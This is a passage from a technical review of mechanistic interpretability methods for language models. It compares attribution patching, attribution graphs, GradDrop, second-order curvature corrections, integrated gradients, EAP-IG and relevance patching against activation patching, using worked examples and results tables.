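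Testing both directions doesn't reveal every interaction. Suppose a unit needs any two of its three inputs to be on, and its output is $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 1$, cut off below 0 and above 1. Removing one input when all three are on changes nothing, and neither does adding one when all three are off. The gradient is also zero in both cases, so changing one input at a time and using the gradient both give every input an effect of zero, in both directions.

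Finding such a unit requires changing several components at once. Kramár and colleagues tested a method called subsampling, which patches random subsets of components, each included with probability $p$. A component's score is the average effect of the subsets that contain it minus the average effect of those that don't. They prove that if components interact only in pairs, the expected score is

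$$\text{single-component effect} + p \times \text{sum of its interactions with the others}$$

They call the second term a bias because they want to estimate the single-component effect, but it is the useful part for finding redundant components. With $p = 0.5$, each input of the unit that needs either one and of the two-out-of-three unit gets a score of −0.5 instead of 0. However, subsampling needs many forward passes to average out the effects of the other components.

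### Features that stay off

If the ReLU unit is a feature in an attribution graph, its two incoming edges at (1, 1) each have a weight of 1, and these weights and the constant of −1.5 correctly add up to the pre-activation of 0.5. But removing one source lowers the feature's activation by only 0.5, so an edge weight used to predict that change is too large by a factor of two, as the gradient is. At (0, 0) the feature is not in the graph, because attribution graphs include only active features.

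Attribution graphs leave out inactive features, which is a problem when a feature's inactivity helps explain the output. Ameisen and colleagues describe a group of "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that are active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar people or for questions with known answers suppress them. Haiku says that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but apologizes when asked about the invented Michael Batkin. To explain the answer about Jordan, we need to know why the "can't answer" features stayed off, but the graph doesn't show them.

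Suppose one of these features has a threshold of zero and receives +3 by default, plus −5 from a "known entity" feature on the Jordan prompt. Its pre-activation on that prompt is −2, so it is inactive, and the Jordan graph contains neither the feature nor the −5 edge. The Batkin graph contains the feature, with an activation of 3. But the "known entity" feature is inactive on the Batkin prompt, so its edge has a weight of zero and neither graph shows the suppression.

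For a ReLU unit in the same situation, activation patching detects the suppression from either prompt. Switching off the suppressor on the Jordan prompt raises the unit from 0 to 3, and switching it on for the Batkin prompt lowers the unit from 3 to 0. Attribution patching detects the suppression only from the Batkin prompt, where it predicts a fall of 5 instead of the actual 3. On the Jordan prompt, the unit is below its threshold, so its gradient is zero and attribution patching predicts no change.

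Ameisen and colleagues work around the missing nodes by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and looking for features active on at least one of them. They can then add the inactive "can't answer" features to the Jordan graph by hand and see which features suppress them. They expect such pairs to be important for many analyses, but using them requires a hypothesis, and one of the main attractions of attribution graphs is that a researcher can explore a prompt without one.

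They also suggest a more automatic approach of removing active features and looking for inactive ones that are only "one ablation away" from switching on. This would work in the example above, but it would fail if two "known entity" features each contributed −5, because removing one would still leave the pre-activation at −2. The suppressors would be redundant, like the inputs of an OR gate.

Studying the weights between features across many prompts doesn't solve the problem either. Most of these weights never matter because the two features are never active together. To filter them out, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the weight $V_{st}$ from feature $s$ to feature $t$ by a measure of how often the two are active at the same time:

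$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

If $s$ always switches $t$ off, the product $a_s a_t$ is always zero, so the filtered weight is zero too. The filter therefore removes the most effective suppressors.

Attribution graphs can show suppression when the target is a node. Output logits have no threshold, so the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" has negative edges from basketball features to the logit for "football". Mazur and colleagues also found negative edges in their graphs of image generators, including from a feature that they think suppresses cat features when the prompt asks for a dog.

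### How often does a neuron's slope mislead?

These examples show how a threshold can cause errors, but not how often this happens in a real model. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that automatically groups and describes the neurons in attribution graphs, but it does not report how often a neuron's local slope is misleading. An appendix covers "non-locality in MLP neurons", but the term refers to distance between tokens in the text.

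Arora and colleagues measured how far a neuron's causes and effects are from the token where it is active. They took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and traced their strongest activations back to the input tokens. The 8 preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. They also looked for the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the next token. In the lowest layer, that neuron was at an earlier position than the prediction more than half the time. These results exclude the beginning-of-text token, which receives most of the attribution in later layers.

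Linear estimates have more chances to fail over long distances, since the information has to pass through attention and often through several layers. But Arora and colleagues also used a linear method to calculate these distances, treating each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant. For a ReLU, that constant is the gradient, which is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. Their measurements therefore miss inputs that matter only because they would push a neuron across its threshold.

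There is some indirect evidence that a neuron's own activation function is not the main source of error. Zhang and Wang argue that its curvature cannot predict the largest term in the error of attribution patching. When scoring neurons, Kramár and colleagues avoid error from the activation function by patching the value after it instead of before it. This choice doesn't change the result of activation patching, but it improves attribution patching's estimate because the threshold no longer lies between the patched value and the output. The threshold still affects the scores of all earlier components that act through the neuron.

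Large errors may also be confined to a few components. In a test on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* found that four components accounted for 80% of the error. This is consistent with only a few patches crossing an important threshold, but other nonlinear steps could produce the same pattern.

### When direct and indirect effects cancel

A small error in a linear estimate can cause a large relative error in a component's estimated total effect when its direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers nearly cancel. For example, if the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. A linear method that gets the direct effect right but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, at −0.99, would estimate the total as 0.01, a tenth of its true value.

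Kramár and colleagues found that such cancellation can push important components far down the ranking. Their remedy, GradDrop, is the second part of AtP\*. It works as follows:

1. Choose a layer and set the gradient through that layer's output to zero, so that the backward pass leaves out every route through it.
2. Calculate the attribution patching score of every component with this modified gradient.
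3. Repeat for each of the model's $L$ layers.
4. For each component, add up the absolute values of the $L$ scores and divide by $L-1$.

The divisor is $L-1$ because one of the scores is always zero, the one that leaves out the component's own layer.

Suppose the model in the example has 24 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through layer 8. Leaving out layer 8 gives a score of 1.00, and leaving out the component's own layer gives 0. The other 22 scores are each 0.01. The combined score is (1.00 + 22 × 0.01) / 23 = 0.053, about half the true effect but five times the original estimate. The combined score is better for ranking the component but still not a good estimate of its effect.

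GradDrop needs a backward pass for each layer, although reusing intermediate results cuts the computation roughly in half. It rarely misses a component that ordinary attribution patching would have found, because leaving out a layer changes only the scores of components that act through it. In a 24-layer model, a component that acts through only three later layers keeps at least 20/23, or 87%, of its original score.

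To check whether cancellation had caused the low rankings, Kramár and colleagues took the three neurons in Pythia-12B whose rankings GradDrop had corrected most and divided the size of each one's direct effect by the size of its total effect. A ratio far above 1 means that an indirect effect cancels most of the direct one. On a prompt about a city and its country, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0.

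The first two fit the explanation well. With a ratio of 12.2, the indirect effect is at least 11.2 times as large as the total, so an error of 9% is enough to reduce the estimate to zero. With a ratio of 5.35, an error of 23% is enough. The median ratio among neurons with any direct effect was only 0.77.

The ratio of 0 does not support the explanation, because that neuron has no direct effect to cancel. GradDrop may have helped because two of the neuron's indirect effects offset each other, but the ratio can't show this. The evidence therefore comes from two neurons on one pair of prompts, and both neurons were chosen because GradDrop had worked on them.

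Kramár and colleagues also found that GradDrop helps less when they averaged over many pairs of prompts. Two effects that nearly cancel on one pair usually don't cancel on another, so a component that scores too low on one pair can still get a high average.

Sometimes two effects really cancel. If a head contributes 1 to the logit difference and a backup head makes up 0.95 when we remove the first, activation patching gives an effect of only 0.05. If the gradient captures this compensation, GradDrop can still give the first head a high score by leaving out the backup head's layer. Kramár and colleagues see this as a partial remedy for activation patching's tendency to underrate such components. If the backup head reacts only once the first head's output drops below a threshold, the gradient misses the compensation, and ordinary attribution patching estimates an effect of 1. That counts as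 a large overestimate compared with 0.05, even though 1 is the head's actual contribution in the unpatched run.

Attribution graphs are less likely to drop a feature because its effects cancel. Pruning ignores the signs of edges, so a positive path and a negative one both increase a feature's influence. A graph can therefore also keep features whose effects cancel completely.

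## Curvature: how large attribution patching's error is and how to correct it

Softmax, normalization and thresholds make the metric a curved function of a component's activation, but attribution patching approximates it with a straight line. In an early measurement of the resulting error, Syed and colleagues (2023) scored the edges of a small attention-only model that completes Python docstrings, once with attribution patching and once with activation patching. The two sets of scores correlated weakly, with an R² of 0.27. The line that best predicted the true effects from the estimates had a slope of 0.53, so Syed and colleagues concluded that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

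The slope doesn't show this. When two sets of scores correlate weakly, the slope of the best-fitting line is smaller than the ratio of their spreads. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so a slope of 0.53 implies that estimates and true effects varied by almost the same amount. Swapping the two variables and refitting the line would give a slope of about 0.51, which would suggest just as strongly that attribution patching halves the effects.

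Syed and colleagues have better evidence for individual edges. For one edge into the keys of an attention head, they moved the activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value. The metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the tangent at the clean value overestimated the total change. The other outliers had the same concave shape. Nanda's account predicts this kind of overestimate when a patch ends in saturation, which is plausible for a key.

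### The second-order correction

In June 2026, Zhang and Wang turned curvature into a correction. If the activation is a vector, its curvature is a matrix, the Hessian $H$, which contains the second derivative of the metric for every pair of entries. The residual error is then

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) - \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

The remainder $\Phi$ is at most $L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$, where $L_3$ limits how fast the Hessian changes along the patch. Zhang and Wang add the first term to the attribution patching score. They never need the whole Hessian, only its product with $\delta$:

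1. Run a backward pass to get the gradient $g$, and keep the record of this computation so that $g$ can itself be differentiated.
2. Take the dot product $g\cdot\delta$, which is a single number, and run a second backward pass from it. The result is $H\delta$.
3. Take half the dot product of $\delta$ with $H\delta$.

Suppose the metric is the product of two entries, $a_1a_2$, and a patch moves them from (1, 1) to (2, 3). The metric rises by 5, from 1 to 6. The gradient at the start is (1, 1) and $\delta$ is (1, 2), so attribution patching predicts a rise of 3. With $\delta$ held fixed, $g\cdot\delta$ is $a_2 + 2a_1$, and its gradient is (2, 1). Adding half the dot product of $\delta$ with (2, 1), which is 2, gives the correct rise of 5.

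The correction is exact here because the third derivatives of a product of two numbers are zero. For a sigmoid they generally aren't, so the correction is only approximate, and for a large patch it can make the estimate worse. Zhang and Wang therefore also offer a multi-step version, which divides the patch into $K$ equal steps and computes a new gradient and curvature at the start of each. The bound on the remainder shrinks as $1/K^2$.

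Integrated gradients is an older method that follows the path with gradients alone. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) to score a network's inputs. Applied to one activation, it averages the gradient along the straight line from the old value to the new one:

$$\delta \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla M(a+t\delta)\,dt = M(a+\delta) - M(a)$$

The two sides are equal because the integrand times $\delta$ is the rate at which the metric changes along the line. If only one component moves and the steps are small enough, integrated gradients must give the activation patching effect.

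The table shows all of these applied to the two-position attention head, where the metric is the weight on the first position and $z$ is the first position's score minus the second's.

| Estimate of the change in attention weight | $z$ from 6 to −2 | $z$ from 2 to −6 | $z$ from 0 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True change | −0.88 | −0.88 | +0.50 |
| Attribution patching | −0.02 | −0.84 | +2.00 |
| One correction step | −0.10 | −3.40 | +2.00 |
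| Five correction steps | −0.92 | −0.91 | +0.52 |
| Integrated gradients, ten points | −0.88 | −0.88 | +0.50 |
| Reliability score | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

In the second column, the tangent happens to be almost right, and a single correction step makes the estimate much worse. Five steps work well in all three columns, and so do ten gradients taken at the midpoints of ten equal intervals.

### A score for unreliable estimates

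The last row of the table is Zhang and Wang's reliability score, the size of the correction relative to the original estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla M\cdot\delta|}$$

A high score is a warning, so one suggestion is to score all components with attribution patching, flag those above a threshold such as 0.3, and correct only these.

The sigmoid shows that the score can be too high or too low. The second patch has a score of 3, although its estimate is off by only 4%. The third patch's estimate is four times too large, but its score is 0 because a sigmoid has no curvature at its midpoint. Like the gradient, the score only contains information about the starting point.

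In a test on 3,600 attention heads and neurons from Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. The score's AUC, the chance that it ranks a bad estimate above a good one, was 0.70. Many of the mistakes probably involve components with effects close to zero, where relative errors are unstable. When Zhang and Wang grouped components by the size of their effects, the AUC was above 0.97 in every group except the quarter with the smallest effects.

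For IOI in GPT-2 small, selective correction with a threshold of 0.1 kept 97% of the benefit of correcting every head, with 28% of the compute. Results elsewhere were more modest. A threshold of 0.3 reduced the median error by 10% to 30% across three models.

### Is the curvature local or downstream?

Zhang and Wang think the error comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, not from the nonlinear step at the patched component. For MLP neurons patched before their activation function, they compared the second derivative of the metric with that of the activation function. The metric's second derivative was 2 to 66 times as large, depending on the model, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. A correction based on the activation function's curvature left errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

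I don't think this comparison supports the explanation for neurons.

 If a neuron has input $z$ and output $f(z)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = M'(f)\,f''(z) + M''(f)\,f'(z)^2$$

The first term is the local curvature and the second is the downstream curvature. Zhang and Wang compare the total with $f''(z)$, leaving out the factor $M'(f)$, which measures how strongly the metric depends on the neuron. This factor differs widely between neurons and can be negative, so omitting it would weaken the correlation and make the correction inaccurate even if all the curvature were local.

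Measurements suggest that most of attribution patching's error is local. Patching a neuron before or after its activation function has the same true effect, so any difference in error between the two estimates must come from approximating the activation function as linear.

| Component | Median error of attribution patching | After one correction step |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron, after activation function | 4–6% | 4–6% |
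| Attention head | 4–7% | 0.5–1.3% |
| Neuron, before activation function | 33–35% | 12–16% |
| MLP layer output (Qwen2.5-1.5B only) | 46% | 16% |
| Residual stream at one layer | 42–45% | 14% |

In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35% before the activation function and 6% after it. The correction also helps much more before the function than after it, as we would expect if the correction mainly captures the function's curvature. In Pythia-410M, even last-layer neurons had an error of 33% when the metric was a single logit, although only the final normalization lies between them and the output.

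For neurons, then, the best remedy is to patch after the activation function, as Kramár and colleagues do. This takes no extra computation and leaves a smaller error than the second-order correction does. Zhang and Wang's explanation does hold for attention heads, but it has to, because they patch the head's output and every remaining nonlinear step is downstream.

### Errors on the most important heads

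The median error is a poor guide to the error on the components that researchers care about most. Zhang and Wang's main measure is therefore the average absolute error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects across all heads. Because the error is divided by this range, an error of 50% can mean that the estimates miss most of the effect.

| Task | Model | Attribution patching | One correction step | Five correction steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
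|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| IOI | Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| IOI | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| IOI | Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| IOI | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Greater-Than | Pythia-410M | 35.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% | 24.6% |
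| Greater-Than | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | 0.6% | – | – |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | – |
| Factual completion | Pythia-410M | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Factual completion | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% | 32.0% |
| Factual completion | Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Factual completion | Gemma-2-9B | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | – |
| Factual completion | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – |

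The errors depend more on the task than on the size of the model. On IOI, attribution patching was off by 15% to 22%, and five correction steps removed most of the error in every model except Pythia-410M. On factual completion it was off by 42% to 69%, and no correction helped much. (GIM, the modified backward pass from Edin and colleagues, was less accurate than plain attribution patching in nearly all of these settings.)

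Part of the difference between tasks may come from the prompts. In IOI, the contrast prompt swaps a name, while in the other two tasks it replaces the third token with a random one, which can be a much larger and less natural change. The lowest error in the table, Gemma's on Greater-Than, is also the least trustworthy. Zhang and Wang note that the task needs a two-digit number to be a single token, and Gemma's tokenizer splits such numbers.

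A single correction step increased the error in only one case, Pythia-410M on IOI, where it rose from 22.3% to 47.5%. Zhang and Wang attribute this to changes too large for the second-order approximation to be accurate, as in the second column of the sigmoid table. Dividing the patch into several steps undid the increase but reduced the error little beyond that.

Large errors don't always change which heads a researcher would select. In GPT-2 small on IOI, the top 20 heads by attribution patching included 19 of the true top 20, and one correction step added the missing head. The step barely changed the ranking of all 144 heads.

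The correction only partly fixed the estimate for head 11 in layer 4, which attribution patching had underestimated by a factor of 4.4. The head's true effect is 0.765, and the correction raised the estimate from 0.174 to 0.404, removing 39% of the error. This moved the head from rank 27 to rank 12, still short of its true rank of 7. Its reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold, so a researcher would have known to check this head. A single exact patching run would have removed all of the error.

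### Why ten steps still leave an error of 41%

With ten steps, integrated gradients has an error of 41% for factual completion in Gemma-2-2B and 64% in Pythia-410M, although its error should be close to zero in every row of the table. It moves one head at a time, and the exact integral equals the patching effect. Zhang and Wang also treat it as the upper limit on accuracy.

Too few steps would be the obvious explanation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends 20 to 300 steps to get within 5% of the integral. But several results in the same paper make this unlikely:

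- Five correction steps and ten gradient steps approximate the path in different ways, so their errors should differ if the path is poorly resolved. On factual completion, they agree to within half a percentage point in all three models that have both figures.
- More steps didn't help in Pythia-410M on IOI. The error of integrated gradients was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35.
- Going from one correction step to five should divide the remaining error by roughly 25 once the steps are small enough. In the same setting, that would reduce 47.5% to about 2%, but the error stopped falling at around 18%.

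The estimates seem to have converged to something other than the reference. Greater-Than in GPT-2 small may be an exception, since the two methods differ there by 10 points. One possible cause is that the reference measures a different intervention. Zhang and Wang describe activation patching once as putting clean values into a corrupted run and once as putting corrupted values into a clean run. Their path integral keeps all other heads at their clean values. If the reference came from corrupted runs, the integral would differ from it no matter how many steps it used.

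Limited numerical precision is another possible explanation. Zhang and Wang kept gradients in 32-bit precision but used mixed precision elsewhere, so rounding could have distorted small differences between runs. Choosing the five heads with the largest measured effects would then favour heads whose measurements happened to be too high.

Neither explanation fits all the data. For the median head in Gemma-2-2B, one correction step reduced the error from 7.4% to 0.8%, which would be very unlikely if the reference were wrong for every head. The problem may be confined to the heads with the largest effects, or the two experiments may have differed in some other way. One could check this directly by running everything for these five heads in 32-bit precision, with several hundred steps, and comparing the integral with the difference between the two end points.

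Until someone settles this, the figures for factual completion are a poor measure of linearization error. In Gemma-2-2B, integrated gradients reduced the error by 11 points, so its estimates must differ from the tangent's estimates by at least 11 points on average. If the integral has converged, curvature does not cause the remaining 41 points of error.

### The cost of a correction

Zhang and Wang try to keep attribution patching fast by computing the second-order correction for all components from one joint Hessian-vector product. This takes 2.2 seconds per prompt on Pythia-410M instead of 0.8.

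The joint product isn't quite the quantity in their formula, though. If all components change at once, component $i$ receives the correction

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^\top \sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

which includes its interactions with every other component $j$. Activation patching of a single component involves only the term with $j = i$. The follow-up paper, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, shows how much this can matter. For IOI in Qwen3-8B, the combined size of the interaction terms was typically 77 times a head's own curvature when all 1,152 heads were included.

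Computing a separate Hessian-vector product for each component avoids the interactions, but the correction then takes longer than the exact patching it replaces. In one test on Qwen3-8B, a single Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patching runs, which can be batched. On Gemma-2-9B, applying five correction steps to 256 neurons took 169 seconds per layer, while exactly patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer took 53 to 125 seconds, depending on the task.

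Integrated gradients for single heads has the same drawback. For Llama-3.1-8B, ten steps for each of 1,024 heads require 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task by Zhang and Wang's estimate. Exact patching needs only 1,024 forward passes. Applying integrated gradients to one component at a time is useful for studying where an error comes from, but not as a substitute for activation patching.

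The follow-up paper proposes using a small number of exact measurements instead. On a given prompt, the errors of many neurons in a layer have the same sign, so a sample can reveal the typical error of the rest. With a budget of 256 exact runs per layer, the method works as follows:

1. Patch 64 neurons exactly, chosen evenly across the range of attribution patching scores.
2. Take the median of their residual errors and add it to the score of every neuron without an exact measurement.
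3. Spend the other 192 runs on the neurons with the largest scores.

On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same computing time only on the largest scores. It was also more accurate than the second-order corrections it was tested against, and much faster. The sample has to be representative. Estimating the shift from the neurons with the largest scores usually made the results worse. (A related version learns from earlier prompts, since the same components are often wrong in the same way.)

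### Integrated gradients for whole circuits

Integrated gradients becomes affordable if all components move along the path together, because each step then needs only one backward pass in total. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, used this idea to score edges. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the input embeddings of the two prompts in $m$ different proportions, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients:

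$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of the earlier component on the clean and corrupted prompts, $e$ and $e'$ are the embeddings, $L$ is the metric with its sign reversed, and $\nabla_v$ is the gradient at the input of the later component. With $m = 1$, this is ordinary attribution patching. Five steps are enough in practice, and three worked about as well. With the blends, KL divergence can also be used as a metric, since its gradient is zero only on the clean prompt.

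EAP-IG is no longer guaranteed to match activation patching, for two reasons. First, all components change together, so each score includes part of their joint effect. For example, suppose both inputs to the unit that computes $\min(1, x_1+x_2)$ move from 1 to 0 at the same pace. The gradient for each input is 0 over the first half of the path and 1 over the second half, so each input scores −0.5. The scores add up to the joint effect of −1, but patching either input alone has no effect.

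Completeness is the property that the scores add up to the total change. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives it from the fundamental theorem of line integrals, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that it holds for curved paths as well as straight ones.

Second, EAP-IG loses completeness for internal components. The embeddings move in a straight line, but the activations that depend on them generally don't. A true path integral would multiply each gradient by the activation's change over that step, while EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, describes a version that sets the activations themselves to intermediate values. Hanna and colleagues found that a similar but slower method performed about as well as EAP-IG.

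They judged the methods by faithfulness, which is how much of the original metric remains when every edge outside the circuit is corrupted. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as those from attribution patching. The difference was largest for subject–verb agreement, where attribution patching missed the crucial edge from the embeddings to the first MLP and its circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges.

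EAP-IG's scores were hardly more accurate than attribution patching's. Their correlation with activation patching was above 0.8 and higher than attribution patching's on every task. But their average error was only slightly lower, and not on every task. EAP-IG also ranked the full set of edges less accurately. Its advantage was limited to roughly the 50 most important edges, which matter most for a circuit. A more faithful circuit therefore does not prove that individual effects are estimated more accurately.

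The intermediate blends may not matter much either. Hanna and colleagues also averaged just two gradients, one from each prompt, and this did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement. Averaging the two gradients cancels the curvature term, as taking the gradient halfway does. This method fails if the component is saturated on both prompts, so the result suggests that such cases were uncommon or unimportant in the other five tasks.

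*EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight path with one that adapts to the model to avoid saturated regions. In the paper's own tests, the gains over EAP-IG varied by task. For the smallest circuits on a country–capital task, EAP-GP scored 83%, EAP-IG 75% and attribution patching 44%. For the largest circuits on IOI, they scored 88%, 86% and 85%, respectively.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), however, later compared both methods on IOI and Greater-Than in two models, and EAP-IG did better every time. On IOI, the area under EAP-GP's faithfulness curve was negative in both models, compared with 0.87 and 0.60 for EAP-IG. EAP-GP also takes about five times as long per step. EAP-IG, the simpler method, is still in use. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it in a large-scale study of how consistent circuits are.

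### How close patching is to linear

Some researchers find that gradient scores are almost identical to the effects of removing components one by one, at least on the simple tasks that people usually test. Good evidence supports this when the components are small. Zhang and Wang broke the residual stream of GPT-2 small into about 2,500 sparse features at each of two layers and scored them on IOI. Before any correction, attribution patching's scores had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the true effects.

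The follow-up paper reports a similar result for single neurons in Gemma-2-9B. On three tasks, with all calculations in 32-bit precision, attribution patching's absolute errors added up to only 1.4% to 1.8% of the total absolute value of the true effects. Unlike a median, this measure gives the most weight to neurons with large effects, so a few large errors would have raised it noticeably.

These results are compatible with the large errors for other components because patching a feature or neuron changes the residual stream only slightly, and the curvature term shrinks with the square of the change. The median error is 4% to 7% for attention heads and more than 40% for MLP layers and the residual stream. Nanda's early tests on GPT-2 small showed the same pattern.

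The error can still be large when many small components are patched together. If the metric curves only slightly as each of 100 features is patched, the separate estimates may all be accurate, but their sum may be far from the effect of patching all 100 at once because interactions between the features add curvature.

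## Whether holding attention and normalization constant improves on the gradient

Second-order corrections and integrated gradients improve a linear estimate by computing more derivatives. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs only one backward pass, but it changes how that pass handles each nonlinear step. It divides a number at the output, such as a logit, among the inputs of each layer in turn. The shares should add up to the same total at every layer, a property called conservation. A component's share is its activation times a coefficient $\rho$, which replaces the gradient. Some LRP rules freeze the same steps as attribution graphs do, so tests of LRP give some evidence on whether freezing works better than differentiating.

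### The rules for transformers

Most of the rules treat a nonlinear step as an input times a factor and hold the factor constant. Linear steps keep their ordinary gradient.

| Step | Formula | What the backward pass does |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | $x \cdot \frac{1}{r}$ | holds the denominator $r$ constant |
| GELU | $x \cdot \Phi(x)$ | holds $\Phi(x)$, the ratio of output to input, constant |
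| Attention | $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ | holds the attention weights constant |
| Product of two factors that both depend on the input | $f(x) \cdot g(x)$ | gives each factor half the credit |

For an activation function, holding the ratio of output to input constant replaces the tangent with a straight line from the current point through the origin. This can change the estimate substantially because GELU dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. At an input of −1, its slope is −0.08, while the ratio is 0.16. A patch from −1 to 1 raises the output by 1.00. Using the tangent gives an estimated fall of 0.17, while using the constant ratio gives an estimated rise of 0.32, which has the right sign but is too small.

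### Double counting in products

Edin and colleagues show why products need a rule of their own. In their example, a component with value $X = 3$ feeds both the query and the key of an attention head, with weights of 4 and 5. The query is then 12, the key is 15 and their product is 180. Removing the component reduces the product to 0, so the true change is 180. The gradient with respect to $X$ is

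$$4 \times 15 + 12 \times 5 = 120$$

and multiplying it by 3 gives an estimate of 360, twice the true change. The first term counts the effect of removing the query as if the key stayed at 15, and the second counts the effect of removing the key as if the query stayed at 12. Halving the gradient gives the correct 180.

Halving is exact here only because $X$ goes to zero. The product equals $20X^2$, so a patch that lowers $X$ from 3 to 2 reduces the product by 100. The ordinary gradient predicts a reduction of 120, and the halved one predicts 60. In this example, halving is more accurate only if the patch removes more than half of $X$. Halving therefore suits removing a component better than swapping between two similar prompts, where the change may be small.

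Halving also fails when a component affects only one of the factors. If $X$ feeds only the query, the ordinary gradient is exact, so halving it gives only half the true effect. Edin and colleagues recognize this problem and call their correction an oversimplification.

Conservation doesn't determine how much credit each factor should get. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that halving, which splits a product's credit equally between its two factors, can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. Its example is the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network multiplies 2 and 3 first, the 4 gets a credit of 12 and the other two numbers get 6 each. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. The leave-one-out effect, the change in output from removing one input, is 24 for every number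 in both networks.

They found the same problem in two small networks that classify handwritten digits. The networks used attention without a softmax and differed only in the order of multiplication. The halved scores for the two networks correlated at 0.79 with each other but close to zero with the leave-one-out effects. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax sits between the two products and prevents this reordering, so the practical importance of the proof is unclear.

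### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) multiplies the change in activation between two prompts by $\rho$ instead of the gradient, and needs the same number of passes as attribution patching. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) tested both methods on 100 pairs of indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, where the contrast prompt in each pair swaps the two names. The table shows the correlation of each method's scores with those from activation patching, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

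| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.55 → 0.99 | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 → 0.97 | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 |
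| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 |

RelP helps most with MLP outputs and the residual stream. The largest gain was for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 large, where the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956. For attention outputs, attribution patching was already accurate in most models, so the gains were small, and RelP did slightly worse in GPT-2 small. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP improved all three correlations, but none reached 0.65.

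Correlations can exaggerate how much a typical estimate improves, because a few very poor estimates can greatly lower a correlation. Nanda had already found that attribution patching fails on the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, and RelP's estimates for that layer were much closer to activation patching's results. A correlation also ignores scale, so a method that halved every effect would still have a correlation of 1 with activation patching.

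Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list constant attention weights among the possible rules for RelP but did not use that rule in their experiments, so these results don't show whether freezing attention helps. Attribution graphs freeze both normalization and attention, whereas RelP as tested held normalization denominators constant but differentiated attention as usual. It also held activation ratios constant and, in Qwen2 and Gemma2, halved the credit in the gated MLPs, which multiply together two vectors computed from the same input.

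They also applied the normalization and activation rules together in every model, so the table can't show which one helped. The activation rule is more likely to have helped, at least in GPT-2 small. When Baroni and colleagues removed normalization from that model, attribution patching of its residual stream did not become more accurate.

### Freezing attention as well

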